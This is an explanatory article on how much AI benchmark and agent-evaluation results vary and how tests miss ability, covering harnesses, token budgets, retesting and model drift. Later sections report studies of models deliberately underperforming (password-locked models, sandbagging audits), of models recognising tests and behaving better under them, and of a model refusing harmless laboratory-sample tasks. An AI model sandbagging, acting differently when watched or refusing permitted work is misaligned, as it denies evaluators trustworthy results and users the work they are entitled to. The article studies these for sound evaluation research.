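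Smaller differences deserve even less attention. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May figures show 3 of 10. AISI may have tested different versions, but chance alone could account for one extra success in ten attempts.

### How much benchmark scores vary

A benchmark with hundreds of tasks gives a steadier score than ten attempts at one task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how steady the score is on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for an agent to fix. They tested all twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random each word choice is. They ran each combination on all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

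The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One model's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% even with the temperature set to zero, which in theory should produce the same output every time. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these early differences led to different ways of tackling the fault.

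One combination, built on the coding model DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. With that much noise, two runs of the unchanged agent would differ by three points or more about one time in six, so a developer who reports a three-point improvement from one run before a change and one run after may not have improved the agent at all. Detecting a true two-point gain on these tasks with 80% probability would take about nine full runs of each version. Some effects are much larger than the noise. With the other harness, for example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 20.4% at temperature zero and 31.4% at its recommended setting.

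Results on the same task also vary a lot between attempts, which the average doesn't show. Given five attempts per task, the combination that averaged 34.4% solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) but only 15.5% every time (pass^5). So on more than a third of the tasks, five attempts would typically include both successes and failures. A stronger model, Devstral-2, averaged 63.5%, solving 76.2% of tasks at least once and 49.1% every time.

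Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, found less variation between full runs. They tested two openly available models on 170 tasks in browser games, each with two ways of controlling the game, and repeated the whole set ten times. The standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.7 and 1.4 points. If every task had been equally hard, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The scores were steadier because the models failed most tasks nearly every time, so luck could matter in only a few games. Even so, the larger model's lead of about one point was no bigger than the ordinary difference between runs.

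A model's score on a single task can vary widely from run to run. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Someone who saw only one run of each could have ranked either model higher.

### Ten runs of one task are not ten tasks

Suppose a system always solves half the tasks of a certain kind and never solves the other half. A tester picks ten of these tasks and runs each a hundred times. The thousand results contain no more information than the first run of each task, because every later run gives the same result. If the tester happened to pick seven solvable tasks, the score will be 70% however many times they rerun those ten tasks.

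Real systems fall between this case and pure chance. Let *m* be the number of tasks and *r* the number of runs of each. Let *V*<sub>between</sub> be the variance of the true success rates from task to task, and *V*<sub>within</sub> the average variance between runs of the same task. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, the standard error of the overall score is

√((*V*<sub>between</sub> + *V*<sub>within</sub> / *r*) / *m*).

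More runs shrink only the second part. The results for DeepSWE-preview allow a rough estimate of both parts. A 34.4% average implies a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226. The 1.5-point standard deviation between runs implies that *V*<sub>within</sub> is about 0.113, which is half the total. The table compares the standard error from rerunning the same 500 tasks with the standard error from using 500 new tasks each time.

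| Runs | Same 500 tasks, in points | New tasks each time, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.5 | 0 |

Treating ten runs of the same 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.7 points, when the correct figure is 1.6. The real uncertainty would be even larger because faults from the same software project tend to resemble one another.

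The choice of tasks matters less when comparing two agents that attempt the same 500 tasks. An unusually hard selection lowers both scores, so a tester who compares them task by task can detect smaller differences. The few people who care only about these 500 tasks can ignore *V*<sub>between</sub> altogether.

### When more tasks do not help

Testing on new tasks of the same kind also has limits. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 recorded attempts to assess how reliable the resulting rankings were. Of these, 29,923 came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results for 54 models and 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks, covering areas such as web browsing, programming and airline customer service.

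Hardy and colleagues used *generalisability theory*, which psychologists developed for problems such as an essay examination with several questions and several markers. The method splits the variation in scores into parts. One part comes from some models being better than others everywhere, and other parts come from a model doing unusually well on one benchmark, with one harness or on one task. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which all these effects add up to the log-odds that an attempt succeeds, and estimated the variance of each effect.

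They then calculated how reliably an evaluation would rank the models. With *b* benchmarks, *h* harnesses and *t* tasks per benchmark, the reliability is

*V*<sub>M</sub> / (*V*<sub>M</sub> + *V*<sub>MB</sub>/*b* + *V*<sub>MH</sub>/*h* + *V*<sub>MBH</sub>/(*bh*) + *V*<sub>MT</sub>/(*bt*) + *V*<sub>E</sub>/(*bht*)).

Here *V*<sub>M</sub> is the variance of lasting differences between models. The next four terms cover advantages a model has only on a particular benchmark, with a particular harness, with a particular pairing of the two, or on a particular task. The last term contains everything else, including luck. A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences, and 0 means it is all noise. Task difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because a hard task affects every model in the ranking.

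With the same total number of tasks, the projected reliability was about 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. Since *b* × *t* stays fixed, the last two terms don't change, and the whole gain comes from averaging out the benchmark-specific advantages. The two figures imply that these advantages caused roughly five-sixths of the noise in a single-benchmark ranking. The projection applies to rankings across varied agent tasks, so a buyer who wants a system only for airline bookings would gain little from adding eight benchmarks on other tasks.

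Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms. Within a single benchmark, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability by no more than 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, the reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153, because the order of the models depended heavily on the harness. Only two of the nine benchmarks could get above 0.75 by adding tasks. Ranking complete products, which are fixed pairs of model and harness, is much easier because the harness is part of what the buyer is choosing. For these pairs, the reliability on each benchmark was already between 0.935 and 0.994.

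The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of about 0.71.

The study checked its estimates of the models' lasting strengths against rankings on four outside benchmarks. Agreement averaged 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of the scores. But three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models, so the advantage is uncertain. The data also contain few repeated attempts by the same model and harness on the same task, so the analysis can't distinguish a lucky run from a lasting, particular strength on that task, whereas Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs can.

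### Success half the time and four times in five

A model's *time horizon*, METR's measure of how long a task the model can complete, depends on the success rate METR requires. The best-known figure uses 50%. A 50% horizon of four hours means that the model fails half of all four-hour tasks, which is easy to forget when someone says it "can do four hours of work".

The horizon for dependable work is shorter than the 50% horizon, and how much shorter depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A system with even odds at four hours has odds of 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. Its 80% horizon is one hour, and its 95% horizon is less than 13 minutes. If the odds instead fall to a quarter with each doubling, the 80% horizon is two hours.

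AISI uses an 80% threshold for its own cybersecurity tasks, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 50% and 80% horizons were both doubling every eight months, which would keep the ratio between them constant. AISI also calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

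Estimates of long time horizons depend on very few tasks. AISI had only six that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If it attempted each one five times and the 30 results were independent, the 95% interval for its success rate on long tasks would start at 88%. But the results cover only six tasks, and completing all six is compatible with a system that can do only 54% of such tasks. AISI allows for this by resampling the tasks as well as the runs when it calculates its error bands, which are very wide for the newest models it tested. Its tasks also aren't long enough to show where those models begin to fail.

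### Measuring the reliability of a system

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted to know whether newer agents had become more dependable as well as more accurate. They devised twelve metrics in four groups, drawing on the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
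| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions and similar cost on each run | Outcomes varied in every model, and the order of actions varied more than the mix |
| Robustness | Coping with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped well with the first two, but many stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than failures, and a score that combines both | The match improved, but on one benchmark models got no better at telling successes from failures |
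| Safety | How often the agent breaks the rules, and how much harm that does | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

One study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The agents also received five rewordings of each task and, in separate runs, worked with tools that failed with a probability of 20%.

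Overall reliability, the average of the first three groups, improved much less than accuracy over those two years, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model knows more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that developers need to work on reliability directly and can't expect it to follow from capability.

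Some of the lag in that comparison is built into the measure of consistent outcomes. For a task with success rate *p*, the measure is (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Four successes in five attempts score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% on every task therefore gains 40 percentage points of accuracy while its consistency falls from 0.64 to zero, because its outcomes become less predictable. But this metric makes up only a ninth of the overall score, so it can't account for the whole result. The finding also comes from two benchmarks, each run with one harness.

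### Errors that repeat

An agent that makes the same mistake every time gives a stable result. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, giving each model five attempts at each task. GPT-5 submitted a repair in all 250 of its attempts, and 44% of the repairs passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five repairs failed. If every attempt had independently had a 44% chance of passing, all five would have failed on only about three tasks.

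Mehta found that the five failed repairs for such a task resembled one another much more than repairs for different tasks did, and inferred that the model misread the problem in the same way each time. This similarity is weaker evidence than the count of 19 tasks, because any two repairs of the same fault will mention the same files and functions. In another experiment, Mehta gave the models reports of faults that someone had already fixed. Each of the four models edited the correct code anyway in at least 60% of attempts.

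The choice of what to score mattered more here than any number of repeats. GPT-5 delivered a repair 100% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70% of the time, but Gemini did better on the tests, with 50%.

The tests can be wrong too. Eight tasks went unsolved in every attempt by all four models. Mehta suspects that the descriptions point away from the real fault. That is plausible, but a test that rejects correct repairs would produce the same record. Someone has to read each task to find out which explanation is right.

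The airline tasks in τ-bench show how large such errors can be. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a review in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, because refusing and doing nothing leave the records in the same state. Such an agent would pass the same tasks on every run, so its pass^k would be 38% for any number of attempts. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, which raised accuracy considerably.

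τ-bench also uses a language model to play the customer. Caban describes an experiment with τ-bench's retail tasks in which agents' success rates differed by up to nine points depending on which model played that part. Compared with real people in four countries, the simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. A tester who always uses the same simulator will get the same bias in every run and may take the agreement between runs as a sign of accuracy.

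Caban proposes treating such faults as multiplying. If the tasks preserve 70% of what a test should measure, the simulator 80% and the grader 75%, then at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, survives. The formula is a useful warning that faults accumulate, but the figure has little meaning because nobody can measure the percentages on a common scale. Caban offers the formula as a heuristic, not a proven result.

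The most consistent result in AISI's network tests also contained an error that repeating the test could not have removed. Late in 2026, AISI tried models on Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above about 74%, so luck is not a serious explanation.

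But AISI had misconfigured a router. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the mistake let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The models clearly could take over the network from that starting point, but because every run used the same router, more successes wouldn't show whether they could have got there from outside. AISI plans to correct the fault and test the two starting points separately.

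## How much ability a test can miss

AISI's misconfigured router made its test easier than intended. Other faults make a test harder and cause false fails, which hide an ability the system has.

### Causes of a false fail

| Cause | Example | How an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable prompt | The questions arrive in a format that the model didn't meet in training | Try several formats and instructions, including the developer's own |
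| Missing tools | A bookkeeping system has no calculator | Repeat the test with the tools that users will have |
| Too little computation | The run stops while the system is still making progress | Raise the limit until the score stops rising |
| Broken task | The marker looks for a file in a folder that the instructions never named | Read the failed attempts, and have a person try the task from the same instructions |
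| Refusal | The model mistakes a harmless request for a dangerous one | Count refusals separately, and ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse |
| Deliberate underperformance | The system gives wrong answers when it could give right ones | Train it briefly on correct answers, then test it again |

The missing folder example is adapted from *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, where El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out that such a test measures guesswork. They also warn that a model trained on one chat format may fail dramatically when given plain text.

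Models sometimes refuse harmless tasks. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) gave a small Anthropic model invented office-style scenarios, and it refused at least one step in 1.1% to 1.6% of the conversations. Nearly all the refusals came in scenarios about tracking laboratory samples, and each one scored zero. The refusals barely affected the total score, but a test made up only of laboratory scenarios might have made the model look much less able.

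Models can also underperform on purpose, and AISI has found that they sometimes manage it when a prompt tells them to.

### A failure caused by the harness

Lencevicius's main experiment shows that changing the harness can make the same model fail a task it had passed. Early in each conversation, the model learned a fact it would later need to choose among ten options. When the harness kept the whole conversation, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 cases. When the harness deleted the oldest messages, including the fact, the model chose correctly in only 15 of 200, about what guessing would achieve. When the harness still deleted messages but the model could look the fact up again, it was right every time.

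With the original prompt, the model succeeded 15 times, a rate of 7.5%, and an evaluator who saw only that result might conclude that the model couldn't do the task. Adding one sentence that invited the model to repeat anything it wanted to carry forward raised the rate to 28.5%. The model often failed to write down the right fact, but it succeeded every time its notes contained that fact.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

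A harness had a similar effect on the best-known AI test result of September 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays simple games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. It scores higher on a level if it uses few actions compared with people. The games produce a lot of text because each view of the board is a 64-by-64 grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, therefore calls managing the game's history a central challenge.

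ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses that differ in what they keep from earlier moves. Before each move, the Standard harness gives the model a record of the game and the model's visible notes, but not the private reasoning behind earlier moves. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest part. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning and replaces old material with a summary.

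ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Adapter, are Astra's best with each harness and come from different effort levels. The harness made far more difference than the effort level. Even without private reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Adapter than its best Standard score. At high effort, the Adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $41,000.

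With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no private reasoning. Perhaps it put more of its thinking into visible notes when it had no private reasoning, and the harness kept those notes. But ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so luck may explain part of the difference.

ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the comparable one because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, but later acknowledged this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

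ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI based on either score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system had this ability. Real work often lacks the fixed rules and definite goals of the games.

### Did the Adapter reveal an ability or supply one?

OpenAI had argued for the first answer before Astra's release. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness. When OpenAI's researchers kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old messages, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. They concluded that the harness had caused much of the model's confusion by making it work out the game afresh before every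 move. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it also uses both settings in its products, so they are realistic conditions for its customers.

ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives the model all the information it needs and leaves it to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. If keeping useful notes is part of the ability being tested, the Adapter does part of the task for the model.

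In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) suggest a way to tell the two cases apart. They say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. If the question is whether a model can translate French words, asking it to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't.

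By this standard, I think the Adapter revealed Astra's ability to work out the games, because it contains no rules or strategies and returns only what the model has already seen or thought. People who play the games also remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so testing with the Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people play under. But the Adapter did supply a memory, so the Standard score is still the better evidence of how Astra would do in a product that doesn't keep the model's earlier reasoning.

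A harness built by people who know the game can supply much more. Researchers at Duke University made one that let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game they knew, but The Decoder reports that the same model scored zero on an unfamiliar game. Astra's result has less of this weakness because ARC Prize used unpublished games.

Programming tools are an intermediate case. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a harness in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test. The model could write and run code to simulate a game, and in 22 of the games it saved working code for later use. Writing that code takes ability, but a player who can run simulations has an advantage over someone who has to imagine each move. ARC Prize's human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. The 85.1% measures the model and its tools together,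 and is weak evidence of how it would compare with a person who had the same tools.

### Which part of the harness mattered?

Lencevicius also tried to separate the Adapter's components, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63 |
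| Summarised | No | No | 36 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 72 |

The first row is the Standard harness and the last is the Adapter. Summarising old messages raised the average by 54 points. Removing the one-sentence invitation then lowered it by 27 points, which is as large as the difference many developers report between one model and the next.

These figures are rough because each rests on a single counted run of each game, and two runs of one game with the Standard harness scored 58 and 18. One of the runs without the invitation replaced an earlier run that had scored much higher. If the earlier run had counted, removing the invitation would have lowered the score by 13 points instead of 27. Lencevicius chose games where the Adapter was already known to help, so the average effect over all the games is probably smaller. Still, the study gives evaluators a reason to publish the exact prompt,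 since a sentence that most readers would skip may change the result.

### Larger budgets

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a finished model's results without retraining it from scratch, such as better prompts, tools and choosing among several answers. They estimated that most of these raised benchmark scores by at least as much as training with five times the computing power would have.

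A test can also miss ability by limiting how much computation a model uses. Evaluators usually set this limit in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in March 2026 with the security company Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. An attempt with the larger budget cost about $10 on average, so the main expense came from making many attempts at many tasks.

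A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made progress over the past year look about 60% faster, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

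Other kinds of task respond very differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by AISI researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models with larger inference compute budgets than evaluators normally use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
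| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. HealthBench scores hardly rose even with more than 600 times the usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity, where larger budgets raised scores on a set of attack tasks but did not meaningfully improve them on a set of defensive tasks. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

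Some of the gains would be hard to get in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues let each model submit up to 999 answers, and in half the attempts they told it whether each answer was right, which a client usually can't do. Models gained an average of 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam with that feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The large-budget scores are therefore closer to the models' best results than to what they can do dependably.

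### When has a score stopped rising?

A score that is still rising at the limit gives only a lower bound on what the system can do. McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding when a curve had levelled off. Let *y*(*B*) be the percentage score with a budget of *B* tokens. They compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

growth = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

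Growth is the number of points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in token budget if it kept rising at the same rate. If growth is below one point, the curve counts as level. A model that scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million has a growth of about 10 points, so its curve is far from level.

A curve counts as level only if the last doubling of the budget adds less than 0.3 points, which is a stricter rule for small benchmarks than for large ones. Each FrontierMath curve covered 12 problems with five attempts at each, so one late success out of 60 adds 1.7 points, and the curve no longer counts as level. On a benchmark with 500 attempts, that takes two late successes. A few lucky attempts can therefore determine whether a model seems to have reached its limit on a small test.

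A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit either, because a poor prompt or a missing tool can keep scores low at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat a lack of improvement as a property of their whole procedure.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by the cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost usually falls at first, because very short attempts almost never succeed, then rises once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is efficient for a buyer or an attacker, but an evaluator who stops there may miss hard tasks that only a few long attempts solve.

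### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

Evaluators rarely know how much ability they have missed. To test methods of uncovering ability, researchers have trained models to show a particular ability only when given a password. They can then measure how much of that ability a method recovers without the password.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover hidden performance on several kinds of task by *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single correct example often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information. When the task was to explain faults in code, training on good examples never brought the model up to its full score. Poor examples also left a gap, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for testing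 abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody may be able to write good examples.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the problem more realistic by giving it to testers who didn't know which models were holding back. The testers had 160 person-hours to find the two among five models, without training any of them. They classified only one of the five correctly. Different prompts raised the honest models' scores about as much as the scores of the models that were holding back, and some of the prompts that helped were unrelated to the task.

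In the next phase, the testers could train the models on correct examples. They still classified only two of the five models correctly, but they now caught one of the two that were holding back. They ran out of time before trying the method on the other one's hacking tasks. When the researchers did so afterwards, training on one correct example raised that model's score by 35 points. The password had restored only 13, so the training recovered everything the model was withholding and then improved it further.

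Training also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points. In noughts and crosses, most models got close to a perfect score after training because their opponent always played the same moves, so they could copy the winning game from the example. Training can therefore reveal an existing ability in one task and teach a new one in another. The difference matters less when checking for danger, since an attacker who can train the model will get the higher score either way.

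Other kinds of training worked less well. Training models not to refuse recovered none of the missing ability. Training on examples from other tasks helped when a model held back on everything, but not when it held back selectively.

The successes come from few models, and both models that held back in the main game were versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability hidden by training may be easier to recover than one a model withholds for its own reasons.

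### When a system recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a system's recognition that someone is testing it, can make an accurate test result misleading. Suppose a bookkeeping system double-checks its entries when a task looks like an exam, but not when a shopkeeper sends it receipts. It may get 99% of the test entries right and 95% of the shop's, and more exam questions wouldn't reveal the drop.

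One sign of evaluation awareness is a remark in the model's written reasoning that the situation may be a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run.

A model may mention a test and then behave exactly as it would otherwise, so that rise doesn't mean that a fifth of the results were wrong. But a model may also recognise a test without saying so, and the harm from evaluation awareness depends mostly on this recognition that evaluators can't see. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of all tests, and never in the ones it recognises. If it recognises 20.6% of the tests, it breaks the rule in about 1.3% of the others. If it silently recognises 90% of them, it breaks the rule in 10% of the others.

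Evaluators can make a system less likely to recognize a test by building the test from real records, with their usual clutter and mistakes. They can also compare the test results with a sample of the system's actual work. If the error rates differ, they should rely on the sample to predict how the system will behave in use, even if they can't tell whether evaluation awareness caused the difference.

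### Is "latent capability" unfalsifiable?

A sceptic may object that no test could refute a claim of latent capability, because even after a thousand failures someone can say that a better prompt would have worked. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability for this reason. The conditional account of capability has the same problem.

The sceptic is right that no number of failures can disprove the claim that some prompt would make this system succeed, though one success would prove it. Until someone produces that success, the latent capability is only suspected. The claim that no prompt could work goes just as far beyond the evidence.

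An evaluator can make a more limited claim that a test could refute by stating the effort, the budget and a safety margin. Suppose specialists spend a week on the prompt and train the system on correct examples. The system then fails to break into a server in 30 independent attempts, each with 50 million tokens and standard hacking tools. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the true success rate under those conditions is below about 10%. If another team reproduced the conditions and the system succeeded half the time, the claim would be false.

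The safety margin allows for attackers with more resources. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points for each doubling of the budget. The success rates AISI measured did rise by roughly equal amounts with each doubling. If the firm that owns the server is worried about attackers with 200 million tokens, two doublings beyond 50 million, it could add 11 points and plan for a success rate of about 20%. The extra points are an informed guess, because a system that has never succeeded has no trend of its own to extend.

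The evaluator should also check that the methods could have found the ability if the system had it. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require testing until extra computation no longer helps the system solve harder tasks. Evaluators can also try their methods on models trained to hide a similar ability. If the methods recovered the ability in nine out of ten of these models, and wrongly credited 5% of incapable models with it, a fail would lower the probability that the tested system has the ability from 50% to about 10%.

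## How long a result stays valid, and what retesting adds

A test result describes one version of a system, used in one way and scored on one set of questions and answers. If the developer changes the system, its earlier passes and fails may no longer hold. If users find better methods, the passes still hold but some of the fails may not. For example, OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings. If the questions or answers turn out to be faulty, the result may have been wrong from the start.

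### Changes to the model

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did this in March, writing an average of 638 characters, but in June it usually gave a one-word answer.

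An earlier version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than themselves and 1. They found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that its behaviour had changed, but that the study did not show a loss of capability.

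The 84.0% comes from the revised study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. This even split addresses the objection, because a model that always guessed "prime" would now score only 50%. But Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84%. GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but it wouldn't have needed much more skill to get its March score.

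Nobody in this exchange showed that the June version could still match the March score with a different prompt, so it is unclear whether the capability survived, though the original prompt clearly no longer brought it out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this distinction is little comfort to a business whose software relied on that prompt. OpenAI offered dated versions of its models so that customers could avoid sudden changes, but kept each one for only a few months. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI also conceded in July 2023 that an update that improved most measures might worsen performance on some tasks.

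### Changes around the model

A product can get worse while its model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the computers and software that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. In the third, a shortcut for finding the most likely next words sometimes dropped the most likely one.

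Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing fault was also rare at first, affecting about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. In a test of 500 tasks with one request each, it would spoil about four tasks and lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the ordinary difference between two runs. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. It affected some users much more often than average, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

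Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three more changes the company made to its programming agent and related products in March and April 2026.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to reduce waiting | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
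| An instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 16 April | 20 April |

The bug was an accident, but Anthropic made the other changes deliberately, after testing them. It had found that the lower effort setting slightly reduced quality. It had tested the word limits for weeks without seeing any loss, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test.

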